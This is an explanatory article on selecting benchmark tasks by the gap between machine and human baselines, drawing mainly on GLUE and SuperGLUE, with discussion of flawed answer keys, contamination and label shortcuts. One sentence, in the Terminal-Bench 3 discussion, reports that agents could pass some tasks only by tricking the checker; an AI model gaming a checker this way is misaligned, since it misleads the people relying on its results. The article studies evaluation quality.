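# Choosing benchmark tasks by the gap between a machine baseline and a human baseline

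## Benchmarks, baselines and headroom

A benchmark is a standard test for machine learning systems. It consists of a fixed set of problems, the answers that count as correct, and a rule for scoring a system's answers. Researchers run different systems on the same problems and rank them by score. For the ranking to be informative, the problems must be solvable but hard enough that systems still get some of them wrong.

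Before releasing a benchmark, builders can run a simple machine system on each candidate type of problem, ask a group of people to do the same problems, and compare the two scores. They then include only the types that people handle well and the machine handles clearly worse.

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, set out this procedure for a benchmark of English language understanding. They wanted a new benchmark because systems had overtaken people on its predecessor, GLUE. In early July 2019, when GLUE was little more than a year old, the best system scored 88.4, while Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, had estimated a score of 87.1 for non-experts.

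### The parts of a benchmark

Large benchmarks usually bundle several tasks. A task is one kind of problem, with its own dataset, answer format and metric, and an item is a single question in a task. BoolQ, one of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, pairs short Wikipedia passages with yes/no questions that people typed into Google. In one item, the passage is about a brand of root beer and the question is whether Pepsi makes it.

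Researchers use these words differently. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) uses "task" for the abstract skill and "benchmark" for the concrete dataset and metric, so a benchmark in that paper is roughly one SuperGLUE task. Bowman and Dahl separate the two because nobody has a general way to prove that a dataset measures the skill it stands for. A benchmark's validity is the degree to which its scores reflect that skill.

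The answer key is the set of answers that a benchmark counts as correct. People usually write it, and it contains mistakes as well as items on which careful readers disagree. Bowman and Dahl give the toy example of whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American speakers would answer no, but some pedants and regulators have argued for yes. A benchmark score therefore measures how well a person's or machine's answers agree with the key.

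A metric turns that agreement into a number. Accuracy, the simplest, is the share of items answered correctly. It can flatter a system when one answer is much more common than the others, and builders then often add F1. For any one answer, precision (P) is the share of the system's uses of that answer that were right, and recall (R) is the share of the items with that answer that the system found. F1 combines them:

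F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In CommitmentBank, another SuperGLUE task, a system must decide whether a short text supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. A system that ignores the text and always gives the most common answer reaches 48.4% accuracy. For that answer its precision is 0.484 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.652, while its F1 for the other two answers is zero. Its average F1 is therefore 0.217, or 21.7 on a scale of 100, which is a fairer description than accuracy of a system that has learned nothing.

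Benchmark builders also have to keep the test data separate from the training data. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the basic method as splitting the data in two, letting developers do whatever they like with the training part, and ranking models on the other part, called the held-out test set. BoolQ has 9,427 training items, 3,245 test items and 3,270 development items for checking a system while work on it continues. Wang and colleagues published SuperGLUE's test items without their answers and limited each user to two submissions a day and six a month, since a developer with unlimited attempts could slowly fit a system to the hidden answers.

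### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

Almost every system now evaluated on such a test is a language model, which acquires most of its ability before it is applied to the task. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next word across billions of words of text. After wrong predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output. BERT, the Google model on which Wang and colleagues built their machine baselines, learned from a variant of this method, filling in missing words using the text on both sides.

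Developers can then fit a pretrained model to a task in two ways. One is fine-tuning, which continues training on the task's labelled items and changes the weights again. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT for each task, with at most ten passes through the training items. SuperGLUE's training sets range from 250 to about 101,000 items, so a low score from a fine-tuned model may reflect scarce training data as well as a hard problem.

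In prompting, the user gives the model an instruction, perhaps with a few solved examples, and the model continues the text with an answer. The model's weights do not change. Jurafsky and Martin place the change to prompting in 2019. Before then, solving a new problem normally meant labelling data and training a classifier. A team that measures a machine baseline by prompting needs no training set.

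Models now learn from large parts of the web, and the people testing them often cannot tell whether the training data included the test items. Jurafsky and Martin call this overlap data contamination, and it inflates the model's score. A contaminated model makes a task look easier than it is, so a team choosing tasks may reject a good one.

### Two baselines and the gap between them

The machine baseline is the score that a simple, standard system gets on a candidate task before the benchmark's builders accept the task. They use such a system to learn what existing methods achieve without special effort. Wang and colleagues put the simplest possible classifier on top of BERT for each task. They also ran a stronger version, BERT++, which for four of the eight tasks was trained on a related dataset and then on the task's own data.

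A machine baseline needs to be compared with the chance level, which is the score obtained by guessing or by always giving the most common answer. On BoolQ, which has two possible answers, guessing at random scores about 50%, while always giving the more common answer scores 62.3%, so a system that scores 65% has learned very little.

The human baseline is the score of a defined group of people on the same task under a stated protocol. The group and protocol matter because there is no single human score. For several of the SuperGLUE tasks, Wang and colleagues hired crowdworkers, people who do small paid jobs online, and gave them brief instructions and some practice items. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a broader group, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, with the same instructions, answer format and tools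 as the AI system. The two protocols could easily give different scores on the same task.

Wang and colleagues also collected answers from five workers for each item and scored the majority vote, which removes many careless errors. If each worker were right on 80% of two-choice items and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right on about 94%. The gain is smaller in practice because wording that misleads one reader tends to mislead others. Even so, a human baseline from voting generally describes a small panel rather than a typical person working alone.

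Many benchmarks have no human baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits the 101 benchmark reports in VLMEvalKit, a toolkit for testing models that handle images as well as text. Of these, 52 give no human baseline, and only one of the other 49 states a time limit for the people who took the test.

With both scores in hand, headroom is a subtraction. Writing h for the human baseline and m for the machine baseline,

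H = h − m

Headroom estimates how much measurable improvement is left on a task. The human and machine scores have to use the same metric and, ideally, the same items. Headroom can be negative. If GLUE's best system of July 2019 replaces the simple machine baseline, the human score of 87.1 minus the system's 88.4 gives a headroom of −1.3. That figure is an average over nine tasks, and the system beat people on only four of them, which is a reason to compute headroom separately for each task.

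Headroom is measured from h rather than from 100 because mistakes and disputed items in the answer key can make a perfect score unreachable. Bowman and Dahl point out that nobody can measure the true upper limit for a task, so the human score serves as a rough estimate of it. Workers with poor instructions will score below what people can really do, and the calculated headroom will then be too small.

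Headroom is different from saturation, the state in which the best systems score so close to a benchmark's ceiling that it can no longer tell them apart. For example, current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes as essentially "solved". In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found saturation in nearly half of 60 language benchmarks, judging by how far apart the top models' scores were relative to the expected noise. They deliberately left the human score out of their definition, since two systems can both beat people and still differ measurably from each other. Builders estimate headroom before release, using one modest system and one group of people, while saturation depends on the scores of the strongest systems, usually some time later.

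### A worked example

Suppose a team is building a benchmark of everyday English and has three candidate tasks, each with 200 test items. It decides in advance to keep a task only if people reach at least 85% accuracy and headroom is at least 10 points. All the figures are invented.

| Candidate task | Chance level | Machine baseline (m) | Human baseline (h) | Headroom (H) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
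| Is this film review positive or negative? | 50 | 93 | 95 | 2 | Drop |
| Which of four legal effects does this contract clause have? | 25 | 41 | 61 | 20 | Drop |
| Which of two events caused the one described? | 50 | 68 | 95 | 27 | Keep |

The film reviews are too easy for the machine. Two percentage points of headroom on 200 items is only four items, and a slightly better system or a slightly different sample of reviews could eliminate that gap.

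The team drops the contract clauses even though they have ten times as much headroom. The human participants got 39% of the items wrong, so their score doesn't show that the questions have clear answers, and a future system that reached 75% would be hard to interpret. It might understand contracts better than the participants, or it might have learned the habits of whoever wrote the answer key. The decision also depends on who the participants were. Practising lawyers might score 90%, and a team building a legal benchmark would then have good reason to keep the task. That reason didn't apply to Wang and colleagues, who wanted tasks that most college-educated English speakers could solve and excluded material such as medical notes and scientific papers.

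That leaves the task about causes. People do it well, and the machine scores 18 points above the chance level and 27 below people.

The table illustrates the headroom filter, which keeps a task only if people do it well and the machine baseline falls clearly short of them. Both conditions are needed because the contract clauses would have passed on headroom alone. Benchmark builders apply the filter late in the selection, once a candidate task has data, an answer key and a metric, but before release. Wang and colleagues first removed proposals with unsuitable licences or formats, then ran the human and machine baselines on the rest. This order avoids paying people to answer questions that the team could never publish.

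### Filtering tasks and filtering items

The team in the example accepted or rejected each task as a whole, so all 200 items about causes went in, including the 136 that the machine answered correctly. Builders can also select individual items, keeping only the questions that a model gets wrong. Bowman and Dahl call this adversarial filtering, and the model used to select the items is the adversary model. They count DynaBench as an example. It is a suite of benchmarks for which a broad group of annotators tries to write questions that fool a reference model.

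Filtering items changes what the scores mean. If the team kept only the 64 questions about causes that its machine system missed, that system would score zero on the new set however easy or hard the task was. The gap between that zero and the human score would not measure how much improvement is left, so the team would need a new system that had no part in the selection to get a usable machine baseline. Filtering items also changes the mix of questions. Bowman and Dahl warn that it can remove questions that test skills the task requires but the adversary model has already mastered. Filtering whole tasks preserves the mix within each task but keeps many items that the machine already answers correctly.

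Benchmark builders can also select items by human performance. In addition to accepting CommitmentBank as a task, Wang and colleagues filtered its items, using only those with annotator agreement above 80%. This removed items on which people were divided, regardless of how BERT performed on them.

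## Why one baseline is not enough

A low machine score does not by itself show that a task is hard. A system can also fail because the answer key is wrong, the instructions are unclear, or an item leaves out information that the answer depends on. A team may want to skip the human baseline to save money, but then it cannot tell from the score whether the task is hard or flawed.

### What a low machine score can mean

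Terminal-Bench 3 tests AI agents, systems that work on a computer by running commands and editing files. Each task has an automatic checker and a reference solution written by the task's author. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examined the 125 tasks that no agent had solved legitimately. For 14 of them, the reference solution failed the check. For another 8, crashes and other infrastructure faults caused at least half of the failures, and agents could pass 4 others only by tricking the checker. For 21 more, the records had too little information to show that a solution existed. The remaining 78 tasks, or 62%, still looked hard.

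The reference solution partly substitutes for a human baseline here, since it shows that somebody can solve the item and that the checker will accept the result. It is weaker evidence than a score from people who have never seen the answer. For 53 of the 78 items, the records also contain only one run of the reference solution.

The same team looked at items that reviewers had rejected before release. Agents' average pass rate was 17% on items that reviewers found ambiguous and 18% on items that were broken or behaved unpredictably. Both rates are low enough that these items could be mistaken for difficult ones.

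Wrong answer keys have a similar effect. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields. On the items whose question or answer had to be corrected, the same models scored between about 8% and 20% before the corrections and between 43% and 52% after them. The experts who made the corrections also consulted model outputs, which may have raised the later scores a little, but a gain of 30 to 40 points is too large to dismiss.

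Missing information is common in programming benchmarks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the items in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Some prompts omit requirements that hidden tests check, so a programmer who did exactly what the prompt asked could still fail. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) describes items that went from very hard to very easy once someone fixed a bug in them.

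### The four combinations

The main reason to test people is that their score also drops when items have wrong answers or missing requirements. But a human score alone is not enough, because it doesn't show what machines can already do. The team in the worked example dropped the film reviews for this reason. On SST-2, a similar but real task in GLUE, people score 97.8% and BERT scores 94.9%.

The table gives the four possible combinations, with a real case of each.

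| | People score high | People score low |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine scores high** | The answers are clear, but little improvement is left to measure. SST-2: people 97.8, BERT 94.9 | The machine has learned labelling habits or shortcuts that people don't know, or the human test was poor. QQP: people 80.4, BERT 89.3 |
| **Machine scores low** | The answers are clear and the machine can't find them, perhaps only for lack of training data. WNLI: people 95.9, BERT 65.1 | The task may need expertise, or it may have wrong labels, unclear instructions or missing information. Ultra-Fine Entity Typing: people 60.2, BERT 55.0 |

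When the human and machine scores are both low, a team can't work out what is wrong from the numbers alone. Wang and colleagues considered Ultra-Fine Entity Typing for SuperGLUE, a task that involves judging whether a detailed label fits a word or phrase. They found it hard to train crowdworkers to do it well. Better training might have raised the human score, or the labels might have been too inconsistent for training to help. To find out which, a team has to rewrite the instructions, try more expert participants or read the items.

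Reading a benchmark's items can quickly show why a machine outscores people on it. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found a SuperGLUE item about what changes an object's motion. Its answer key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. Nobody can get both right by understanding physics or English. A trained system might get both right because it can learn accidental patterns that the training and test items share, as Declerck and colleagues point out. People taking a short test have no chance to learn such patterns, so a machine can score high where they score low.

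Benchmark builders hope for a high human score and a low machine score. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, recently produced this result. It consists of small interactive puzzles with no instructions. People could solve every one, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. The AI score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people, so one figure can't simply be subtracted from the other. Still, the human result shows that the puzzles can be solved.

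### People and machines on GLUE

Nangia and Bowman measured human performance on all nine GLUE tasks about a year after the benchmark's release. For each task, they took up to 500 test items and scored the majority vote of five crowdworkers, who had learned the task from brief instructions and 20 practice items. People averaged 87.1, BERT averaged 80.5, and the best system at the time, a BERT variant they call BigBird, averaged 83.9.

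The table shows the results by task and two follow-up tests that the next part explains. The CoLA and STS-B rows show correlations multiplied by 100, and the other rows show accuracy. Where a task has two metrics, the table gives only the first, but the averages include both.

| Task | People | BERT | Headroom | Headroom where all five workers agreed | BERT with at most 500 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
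| CoLA: is this acceptable English? | 66.4 | 60.5 | 5.9 | 14.4 | 37.2 |
| SST-2: positive or negative? | 97.8 | 94.9 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 88.1 |
| MRPC: do two sentences mean the same? | 80.8 | 85.4 | −4.6 | 1.3 | 74.0 |
| STS-B: how similar are two sentences? | 92.7 | 87.6 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 77.3 |
| QQP: are two questions duplicates? | 80.4 | 89.3 | −8.9 | −3.1 | 75.4 |
| MNLI: does one text support or contradict another? | 92.0 | 86.7 | 5.3 | 2.1 | 61.8 |
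| QNLI: does a sentence answer a question? | 91.2 | 92.7 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 85.7 |
| RTE: does one text support another? | 93.6 | 70.1 | 23.5 | 24.4 | 61.5 |
| WNLI: does a sentence support one reading of a pronoun? | 95.9 | 65.1 | 30.8 | 38.2 | 65.1 |
| Average | 87.1 | 80.5 | 6.6 | 10.2 | 68.5 |

Two tasks, WNLI and RTE, account for more than 90% of the average headroom of 6.6 points. On the other seven, people led BERT by an average of only 0.6 points.

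WNLI uses Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs everyday knowledge to work out what a pronoun refers to. People scored 95.9% on it, which they could not have done if its labels were random. BERT scored 65.1%, the same as a system that always gives the more common answer, and in May 2019 no system on the GLUE leaderboard had done better. Several research teams explained their poor results by saying that the task must be broken, and the paper that introduced BERT called it "problematic". This was a reasonable guess from the machine scores alone, since a task with random labels would have produced the same result.

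Wang and colleagues noted that sentences from WNLI's training set often reappear in its development set with a different statement and the opposite label. A system that memorised the training items could therefore score far below chance. The human score showed that the answer key was sound, but it couldn't reveal this problem, because people who see only 20 practice items have little to memorise. Within months, systems with extra training data reached 90.4% on WNLI.

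RTE has the second-largest gap, and much of that gap came from the choice of machine baseline. RTE and MNLI pose nearly the same problem, and people did about equally well on both. BERT scored 86.7 on MNLI, with 393,000 training examples, but 70.1 on RTE, with 2,500. BigBird was trained on several sentence-pair tasks together, including MNLI, and scored 85.1 on RTE, which reduced the gap from 23.5 points to 8.5.

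On QQP, which asks whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates, people did worse than BERT. They matched the answer key on only 80.4% of items, compared with 89.3% for BERT, and were further behind on F1, at 59.5 against 72.1. Either BERT was better than people at recognizing duplicates, or it had learned something about the answer key that they hadn't. Without the human baseline, BERT's score might suggest that nearly 11 points of improvement were left.

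### Why people lost on QQP and MRPC

Nangia and Bowman suspected that the instructions were the problem, since they had no access to the guidelines behind QQP's labels and couldn't write short instructions that matched them. In their sample of items, questions about preparing for a job interview and for a *first* job interview are labeled duplicates, while questions about charging a 10,000 mAh power bank and a 13,000 mAh one are labeled different. A careful reader could defend either decision but would struggle to predict both.

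To test this explanation, they rescored people and BERT on only the items where all five workers agreed. This removes items with unclear instructions, but also items that are difficult in themselves. BERT had learned the labelling conventions from thousands of examples, so it should benefit mainly from the removal of the difficult items. If people gained more than BERT, unclear instructions were a likely reason.

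The human average rose by 6.6 points to 93.7, while BERT's rose by 3.0 points to 83.5, so the average gap between them widened from 6.6 to 10.2 points. People went from 4.6 points behind BERT to 1.3 points ahead on MRPC, and from 8.9 points behind to 3.1 behind on QQP.

The averages make the case look stronger than it is, because choosing items by human agreement automatically raises human scores. The five independent workers imagined earlier, whose majority vote was right on about 94% of all items, would be right on 99.9% of the unanimous ones, a rise of almost six points even if the instructions were perfect. On WNLI, most of the widening of the gap came from a drop in BERT's score, from 65.1 to 59.3. If BERT was giving the more common answer every time, the drop only means that this answer was less common among the unanimous items.

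The errors that remained are better evidence. Even when all five workers agreed, their answer differed from the key on about 10% of MRPC items and 11% of QQP items. Independent careless mistakes would almost never produce that. On SST-2, unanimous answers always matched the key. Either the workers shared an understanding of "duplicate" or "means the same" that differed from the one used to make the key, or the key contained many errors. In both cases, their low scores are a poor measure of how well they read English.

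The second test reduced BERT's advantage in training data. Nangia and Bowman retrained it on at most 5,000, 1,000 and 500 examples per task, and its average score fell from 80.5 to 75.8, 70.7 and 68.5. On QQP, it scored above people with 5,000 examples (82.2) but below them with 1,000 (77.8). On MRPC, which has only about 3,700 training examples, its score fell from 85.4 to 78.5 with 1,000, against 80.8 for people. So BERT beat people on these two tasks only when it was trained on far more labelled examples than they had seen.

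This result fits with BERT having learned the answer key's conventions, but it can't prove it. BERT also lost 25 points on MNLI, where people easily matched the answer key, when its training set shrank to 500 examples. Less data makes a system worse at the skill itself as well as at matching the annotators' conventions.

There is more direct evidence that QQP's labels contain a shortcut. In *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) predicted the labels without using the text of the questions. They used only how often each question appeared in the dataset and how many other questions had been paired with both. This gave 79.6% accuracy on a test set where always giving the same answer would score 50%. It probably worked because Quora had too few non-duplicates and added pairs of related questions, and many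 of those questions may appear only rarely in the dataset.

A system can benefit from those counts without receiving them as input. Zhang and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of neural network, on the text alone and then tested it on pairs of identical questions. It still tended to give lower duplicate scores when the question appeared only once in the dataset. They didn't test BERT, and their test set differed from GLUE's, so their result doesn't show how much of BERT's nine-point lead came from the shortcut. On MRPC, the same features did no better than always giving the most common answer, so unfamiliar labelling conventions are the more likely explanation there.

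### What agreement with the answer key shows

If people with brief instructions match the answer key on 95% of items, the task is learnable and its labels are mostly consistent, but it may not measure the ability it is named for. For example, items in CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, test whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. But Nangia and Bowman's instructions asked workers to judge whether a native speaker had said the sentence. Workers could have answered from how the sentence sounded, without considering the grammar, and a high score would not have shown which judgment they had made.

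HellaSwag is a more serious case, because it would have passed the headroom filter easily. It is supposed to test common sense by having models choose the most sensible of four endings to a short text. Its builders aimed for about 95% accuracy from people and less than 50% from the best systems of 2019. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) deleted the opening text or replaced it with filler, leaving only the endings. About 68% of the models' predictions stayed the same. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model still chose the right ending on about 62% of items, compared with 84% with the full text and 25% expected from guessing.

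An early language model wrote the benchmark's wrong endings, and many of them are nonsense. In one, a car seat looks better with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl" covers. People can reject that ending without thinking about the situation, so the bad writing may have contributed to their 95% score. The models of 2019 evidently couldn't exploit this flaw as well as the newer ones that Chizhov and colleagues tested. The large gap at launch was therefore real, but later systems may have closed it partly by learning to spot machine-written text.

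*How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018) asked whether high scores on Winograd schemas and on SWAG, HellaSwag's predecessor, show that a system has common sense. Adding more people to the human baseline can't answer that question, because it would only show that more people agree with the same answer key on the same items. A team can learn more by deleting part of each item and rerunning the machine system it already has.

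## How SuperGLUE chose eight tasks from about thirty

Wang and colleagues published scores for the eight tasks they kept for SuperGLUE and for several they rejected. They never stated a numerical minimum for the gap between the machine and human baselines, but comparing the two sets of scores gives a rough estimate of it.

### The call for proposals and the six criteria

In 2019, the team invited natural language processing researchers to propose tasks and received about 30. It judged them by six criteria. A task had to test whether a system can understand and reason about English text. It had to be beyond current systems but solvable by most college-educated English speakers. It needed an automatic metric that agrees with human judgments of quality, which some text-generation tasks lack. Public training data had to exist already, the input and output had to be fairly simple, and the licence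 had to let researchers use and redistribute the data.

A team can check most of these criteria by reading the dataset and its documentation. Wang and colleagues rejected many collections of medical text because users need permission and credentials from the data's owners. They rejected QuAC, in which a system answers a series of connected questions, and STREUSLE, which labels multiword expressions and broad word meanings, because the formats differed too much from the rest and they worried that users would spend their time designing special models for these tasks. They also list insufficient headroom as a reason for these early removals, so they may have dropped some proposals based on scores others had published.

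Six proposals remained after testing with human and machine baselines. The other two tasks in SuperGLUE, RTE and the Winograd schemas, came from GLUE, where they had been the hardest for machines.

The selection seems to have taken several rounds. One reviewer of the conference submission by Wang and colleagues counted only six tasks, without BoolQ and the news-reading task ReCoRD, so the team must have added those two later. A table caption in an early version of the paper also includes instructions for reading the scores on GAP, a pronoun task, but the table has no GAP column, so the team probably removed GAP late.

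### The tasks they rejected

The team named rejected tasks only with their creators' permission. The table lists the seven rejected tasks for which the team gave scores, with correlations multiplied by 100.

| Rejected task | Metric | BERT | People | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Reactions: how distressed was the writer of this message? | Correlation | 55 | 35 | −20 |
| Empathetic Reactions: how much empathy did the writer feel? | Correlation | 45 | 45 | 0 |
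| PAWS-Wiki: do two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same? | Accuracy | 91.9 | 84 | −7.9 |
| Quora Insincere Questions: does the person asking really want an answer? | F1 | 67.2 | 66.7 | −0.5 |
| GAP: which of two names, if either, does a pronoun refer to? | F1 | 91.0 | 94.9 | 3.9 |
| Ultra-Fine Entity Typing: does a label fit a word or phrase? | F1 | 55.0 | 60.2 | 5.2 |
| Query Well-Formedness: is a search query a correctly written question? | Accuracy | 82.3 | 88.4 | 6.1 |
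| Discovering Ongoing Conversations: does one snippet of a play continue another? | F1 | 51.9 | Not given | Unknown |

Wang and colleagues call their human baselines conservative and say that the scores depend on how clear the instructions were and how hard the workers tried. On Empathetic Reactions, the answer key was probably a bigger problem than either. *Modeling Empathy and Distress in Reaction to News Stories* (2018) describes how participants read news articles and rated their own feelings on a list of adjectives such as "tender" and "alarmed". *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) explains that the scores in the answer key therefore come from the person who wrote the message rather than an outside observer.

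The crowdworkers saw only the message and had to guess the ratings. In one example from their instructions, the writer hates ISIS and worries about the "poor people who are trying to survive", yet has an empathy score of 1, the lowest possible, which few readers would guess. As on QQP, BERT had the advantage of learning patterns in the labels from training examples.

The human score for Query Well-Formedness has a different weakness, because it measures how well one person predicted a vote by crowdworkers. For *Identifying Well-formed Natural Language Questions* (Faruqui and Das, 2018), five crowdworkers judged each query, which counted as well-formed only if at least four said it was. One of the two researchers then labelled 1,000 test queries and matched the crowd's labels on 88.4%. Three of five workers accepted "what countries have genocide happened in?", so it counts as badly formed,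 though a competent reader could easily disagree. At least four workers agreed on only 76.5% of the queries in the dataset. A vote by several new readers might have matched the crowd's labels more often than one researcher did, and a gain of four points would have given the task as much headroom as some of the tasks that the SuperGLUE team accepted.

This task also shows how quickly the gap can shrink. Faruqui and Das's best system scored 70.7% in 2018, 17.7 points below the human baseline. A year later, BERT had cut the gap to 6.1 points.

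The team gave no human score for Discovering Ongoing Conversations. About 90% of the snippet pairs in the dataset are not continuations, and BERT's F1 was only 51.9. When the team balanced the two answers, F1 rose to 88.4, so the task's apparent difficulty depended on the mix of answers. The team also read some of the items and found them difficult for people, because the snippets gave little context and came from plays in early English. It rejected the task for both reasons.

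### The eight tasks they kept

The next table gives the test scores for the accepted tasks. The four tasks for which BERT++ had extra training are CommitmentBank, BoolQ, RTE and COPA. Where a task has two metrics, headroom is the difference between the human and machine averages of those metrics. The team also averaged the two metrics when computing the overall SuperGLUE score.

| Accepted task | Metric | BERT++ | People | Headroom |
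|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommitmentBank: does a text support a statement? | Accuracy / F1 | 90.4 / 84.7 | 98.9 / 95.8 | 9.8 |
| BoolQ: what is the answer to a yes/no question about a passage? | Accuracy | 79.0 | 89.0 | 10.0 |
| WiC: does a word have the same meaning in two sentences? | Accuracy | 69.5 | 80.0 | 10.5 |
| RTE: does one text support another? | Accuracy | 79.0 | 93.6 | 14.6 |
| MultiRC: which answers to a question about a paragraph are true? | F1 / exact match | 70.0 / 24.1 | 81.8 / 51.9 | 19.8 |
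| ReCoRD: which name fills the gap in a sentence about a news story? | F1 / exact match | 72.0 / 71.3 | 91.7 / 91.3 | 19.9 |
| COPA: which of two events is the cause or effect of another? | Accuracy | 73.8 | 100.0 | 26.2 |
| WSC: does a pronoun refer to a given noun? | Accuracy | 64.3 | 100.0 | 35.7 |
| Average | | 71.5 | 89.8 | 18.3 |

In an early version of the paper, Wang and colleagues admitted that the average gap was "not *massive*", even though they had looked for the hardest tasks available. They took this as a sign that BERT already understood ordinary sentences fairly well.

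The largest gap, 35.7 points on WSC, is a poor measure of how well BERT resolved pronouns. A system that always gives the more common answer scores 65.1%, slightly more than BERT++. With only 554 training items, BERT++ had apparently learned nothing useful, so the gap is between people and a system with no skill at the task. No sentence in WSC appears in more than one of the training, development and test sets, unlike in WNLI, GLUE's version of the task.

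The human scores in the table were also measured in different ways. The team used crowdworkers for CommitmentBank, BoolQ, COPA and WSC, and took the other scores from earlier work. For MultiRC, the published human score covers only part of the test set used for BERT++. For the WiC task, *WiC* (2018) reports the average of four people working alone, who scored 79%, 79%, 80% and 82% on 100 items each. A majority vote would probably have scored higher. WiC may therefore have had more headroom than 10.5 points, and its place near the bottom of the accepted tasks may be partly due to how its human score was calculated.

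The case for including RTE and WSC is weaker when the machine baseline is the best system of the time instead of a simple one. By mid-2019, the leading systems scored 86.3% on RTE and 90.4% on WNLI, which left gaps of 7.3 and about 5.5 points to the human scores. Wang and colleagues kept both tasks because they expected the remaining gaps to be hard to close. To apply the filter consistently, a team has to decide in advance whether m is the score of a simple system or of the best one, since RTE and WSC would pass comfortably with the simple system's score but might not with the best system's.

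### The cut-off that the scores imply

Every rejected task with two published scores had a headroom of 6.1 points or less, and every accepted task had at least 9.8. If the team used a fixed cut-off, it was therefore between about 6 and 10 points. The team never stated one, but it did say that the gap on Query Well-Formedness was smaller than it was willing to tolerate.

The minimum human score is harder to find. SuperGLUE kept WiC, with a human score of 80, but rejected PAWS-Wiki at 84 and GAP at 94.9, so the human score alone didn't decide these cases. The 85% minimum in the earlier worked example would have excluded WiC, so the team evidently set no minimum that high, although it might have set a lower one. The team says its filter removed tasks that were too hard for people without extensive training. But every rejected task with both a human and a machine score would have failed for too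 little headroom anyway, so the published figures include no task like the contract clauses in the worked example, which had a large gap and a low human score.

The published scores may also differ from those the team used during selection. The paper's machine baseline is BERT-large, the bigger of the two standard versions of BERT. But Bowman, one of SuperGLUE's creators, says in the talk *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models* that the team filtered the candidates with BERT-base. The smaller model usually scores lower, so the accepted tasks probably had larger gaps when the team chose them than they have in the table.

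*Unsupervised Question Answering by Cloze Translation* (2019) reports 80.9% for BERT-base on Query Well-Formedness, against the SuperGLUE team's 82.3%. Using the lower score would raise the headroom from 6.1 points to 7.5. BERT++ scores on accepted tasks changed by similar amounts between versions of the SuperGLUE paper. They fell from 77.4 to 73.8 on COPA and from 68.5 to 64.3 on WSC, and rose from 77.7 to 79.0 on RTE.

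Headroom depends even more on which items are scored. On the development sets, BERT++ scored 74.9% on WiC, and its two scores on CommitmentBank averaged 95.7. Subtracting these from the human scores would have left headroom of 5.1 points on WiC and 1.7 on CommitmentBank, less than on some tasks that the team rejected. CommitmentBank's development set has only 57 items, so a few lucky answers could have reduced its headroom considerably. The test scores are more reliable, but several also come from small sets, so a difference of a few points between two tasks may be noise.

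Small changes in the cut-off can affect how models rank as well as which tasks are included. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) averaged the published SuperGLUE results of 55 models over different combinations of the eight tasks and found that the models' rankings varied widely. If the SuperGLUE team had set its cut-off at 12 points, for example, it would have dropped CommitmentBank, BoolQ and WiC, and some models would probably have changed places on the leaderboard.

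Before publication, a reviewer asked whether Wang and colleagues had any deeper reason for choosing these tasks than that they were "more difficult". The headroom filter can't provide such a reason, because it can't show whether the remaining tasks cover different parts of language understanding or how much weight each part should have. The team gave all eight tasks equal weight because it had no fair way to choose other weights.

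### PAWS: an easy task or a low human score?

PAWS has the most puzzling human score of the rejected tasks, 84% from a majority vote of five workers. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built it to expose systems that compare the words in two sentences but ignore their order. Such a system would treat "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" as having the same meaning. People rarely make that mistake, so the human score is surprisingly low.

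PAWS reports much higher agreement. Some of its sentence pairs come from swapping words automatically and others from translating sentences into German and back. Five people judged each pair. On the word-swapped Wikipedia pairs, individual answers matched the majority answer 94.7% of the time. Dropping pairs on which fewer than four people agreed raised the figure to 97.5%.

Agreement of this kind isn't the same as accuracy. With two possible answers, at least three of five people always agree, so five people flipping coins would match the majority about 69% of the time. If the researchers kept only the pairs with four or five matching answers, this would rise to 83%. The real figures are well above these levels, which shows that the judges mostly saw the same distinction. But the researchers measured the 97.5% on pairs they had selected for agreement, so new readers would probably do a little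 worse.

The agreement figures also leave out many of the pairs in the final dataset. To balance the two labels, Zhang, Baldridge and He used rules to create new pairs from existing ones. If sentence A meant the same as B but not C, they paired B with C and labeled the pair as different. If A meant the same as both, they labeled B and C as the same. The paper's counts imply that at least 25,000 of the 65,401 pairs in PAWS-Wiki got their labels this way, without anyone judging the pair directly. A mistake in either original label usually carries over to the new pair, and B and C can differ noticeably in meaning even when each differs only slightly from A.

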